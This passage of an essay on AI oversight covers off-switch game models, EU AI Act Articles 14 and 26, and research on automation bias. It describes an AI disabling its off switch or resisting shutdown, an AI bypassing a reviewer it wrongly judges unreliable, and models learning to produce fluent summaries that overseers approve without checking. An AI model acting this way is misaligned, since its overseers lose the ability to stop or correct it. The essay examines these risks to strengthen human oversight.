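Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person is discerning. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were random. The paper's example of when waiting is wrong is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what to do and the toddler has little idea, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

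In this model, approval fatigue also leaves the AI with no reason to wait for the reviewer. If she approves 97% of actions without looking at them, her decision carries no information, and waiting is worth 0.97 × (2p − 1), slightly less than acting.

Greater confidence has the same effect even if the reviewer hasn't changed. An AI with p at 0.85 should wait for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, but once p reaches 0.95, it should act without her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if the person is not fully rational, an AI that keeps its off switch must be uncertain. But p is only the AI's own estimate, so if it puts p at 0.95 when the true value is 0.80, it will bypass a reviewer who is more reliable than it is.

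Now suppose p is 0.85 and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, but the AI's estimate of r is still 0.80, from before her training. The AI acts alone and makes 15 errors per hundred actions, when waiting for her would have led to 10. Because it no longer asks her, it can't discover its mistake, and if she then loses practice and falls to 0.80, the estimate becomes self-fulfilling.

When the AI's estimate of a reviewer's reliability is too low, she loses the power to stop the system, whereas in ordinary deferral she would lose only some cases. An estimate that is too high does less lasting damage, as in the deferral loop, because the AI keeps asking her and someone can notice her errors.

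Models of this kind tend to leave such changes out. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two AI agents and explicitly assumes that the human plays a fixed strategy. That assumption fails if the person's accuracy depends on how often the agents consult her.

The natural reply is that an AI's willingness to be stopped should not depend on its estimate of the person. Both p and r come from the system the person is supposed to be checking, so a fault in the system can disable the check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves also note that if the AI has other ways of learning what people want, it may do best to disable the switch, learn, and then decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that private information can lead even well-aligned agents to resist shutdown.

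Unequal stakes also favour deference. If a bad action costs more than a good one gains, waiting beats acting when

r/(1 − r) ≥ p/(1 − p) × gain/loss.

With p at 0.99 and equal stakes, the reviewer has to be right 99% of the time. If a bad action does 50 times as much harm as a good one does good, 66% is enough, even though she will wrongly block a third of the good actions. So when the potential harm is severe, it is still worth waiting for a fairly mediocre reviewer.

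A developer could therefore use the reliability estimate to decide whose answer to take on routine cases, but make it a fixed rule that people can stop the system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar idea from Paul Christiano, which is to reward deference directly in training and penalize attempts to avoid shutdown. It also cites the argument against unconditional obedience that when people are not perfectly rational, an AI that acts on a good model of what they want can serve them better than one that follows their instructions literally.

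That drawback seems acceptable while nobody can verify p or r well. But a fixed rule protects only the reviewer's authority. A reviewer who refuses only 5% of dangerous commands will seldom press the switch in time, even if the rule guarantees that she can.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act gives people this authority and addresses their reliability. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and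 support them, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

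In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they think the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They consider its duty on automation bias weak. The duty requires only that overseers can be aware of the bias, not that anyone reduce it, and the earlier experiments with warnings suggest that awareness reduces the bias without removing it. The duty also falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organization that uses the system and depends partly on conditions there. Finally, the duty is hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

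For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each misses 40% of false matches independently, both miss only 16%. But that figure could be close to 40% if they tend to make the same mistakes because both have seen the system's answer.

The two articles don't specify how overseers should keep their competence. Neither sets a detection rate, a minimum amount of unaided work or a periodic test like the ones reactor operators must take. One could read the requirement that overseers "have" the necessary competence as a continuing duty, so that an organization whose reviewers had lost their skill would be in breach. But the wording includes no way to find out whether they had lost it. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar complaint about how much overseers have to understand.

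Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion warning that people working with AI "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, no longer mention this. Technical standards still in preparation could fill part of the gap, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to current research on automation bias. The postponement gives the drafters more time, but it also gives organizations more time to introduce AI before any duty applies. Any organization that does so without first testing its staff loses the chance to measure how accurate they were before using AI.

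### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue against relying on people because "oversight degrades the overseer". Extended use of AI, they say, weakens the vigilance, judgement and skill that oversight requires. They also describe a feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves plans that sound fluent. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success in training, the next version learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

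The evidence for this claim is fairly strong on attention, which fell within the first hour in the flight simulations. It is much weaker on skill, because the colonoscopy studies disagree and Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and early findings about essay writing. They call the feedback loop "potential", and nobody has yet observed all of it.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while a long plan is already under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The coding study suggests that people can adapt quickly when someone shows them what they missed. It provides no evidence that they adapt without being shown, and its participants worked with the agent for only one session.

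The opposite view is that an organization can design and maintain oversight like any other safety measure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and divide it into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, other staff watch for trends across many cases, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the model, so no single reviewer has to catch everything. If a later audit found half of the 200 harmful actions in the example above, 100 would remain. However, an audit may come too late to prevent harm, and the layers help less if everyone in them trusts the same AI output.

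These views conflict less than the slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues' claim is about how developers and organizations now build and use agents, and they propose many remedies. Reviewers would record their own view before seeing the AI's, take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, face planted errors and regularly do the work without AI. Several of these, such as breaks and planted errors, don't depend on a tired reviewer's judgement. If they work, the decline is avoidable. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

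Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about whether organizations will pay for this maintenance and whether it would keep detection high for years. The signs on the first question are not encouraging. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. There is hardly any evidence on the second question, because experiments on supervising agents have lasted only about one session. Aviation and nuclear power show that an industry can require practice and testing, but people who supervise AI agents get a new system every few months, unlike pilots and reactor operators.

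Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. Because automatic review is the default, those reviewers will get less everyday practice at judging commands than earlier users did, although that practice may have taught many earlier users only to click "approve".
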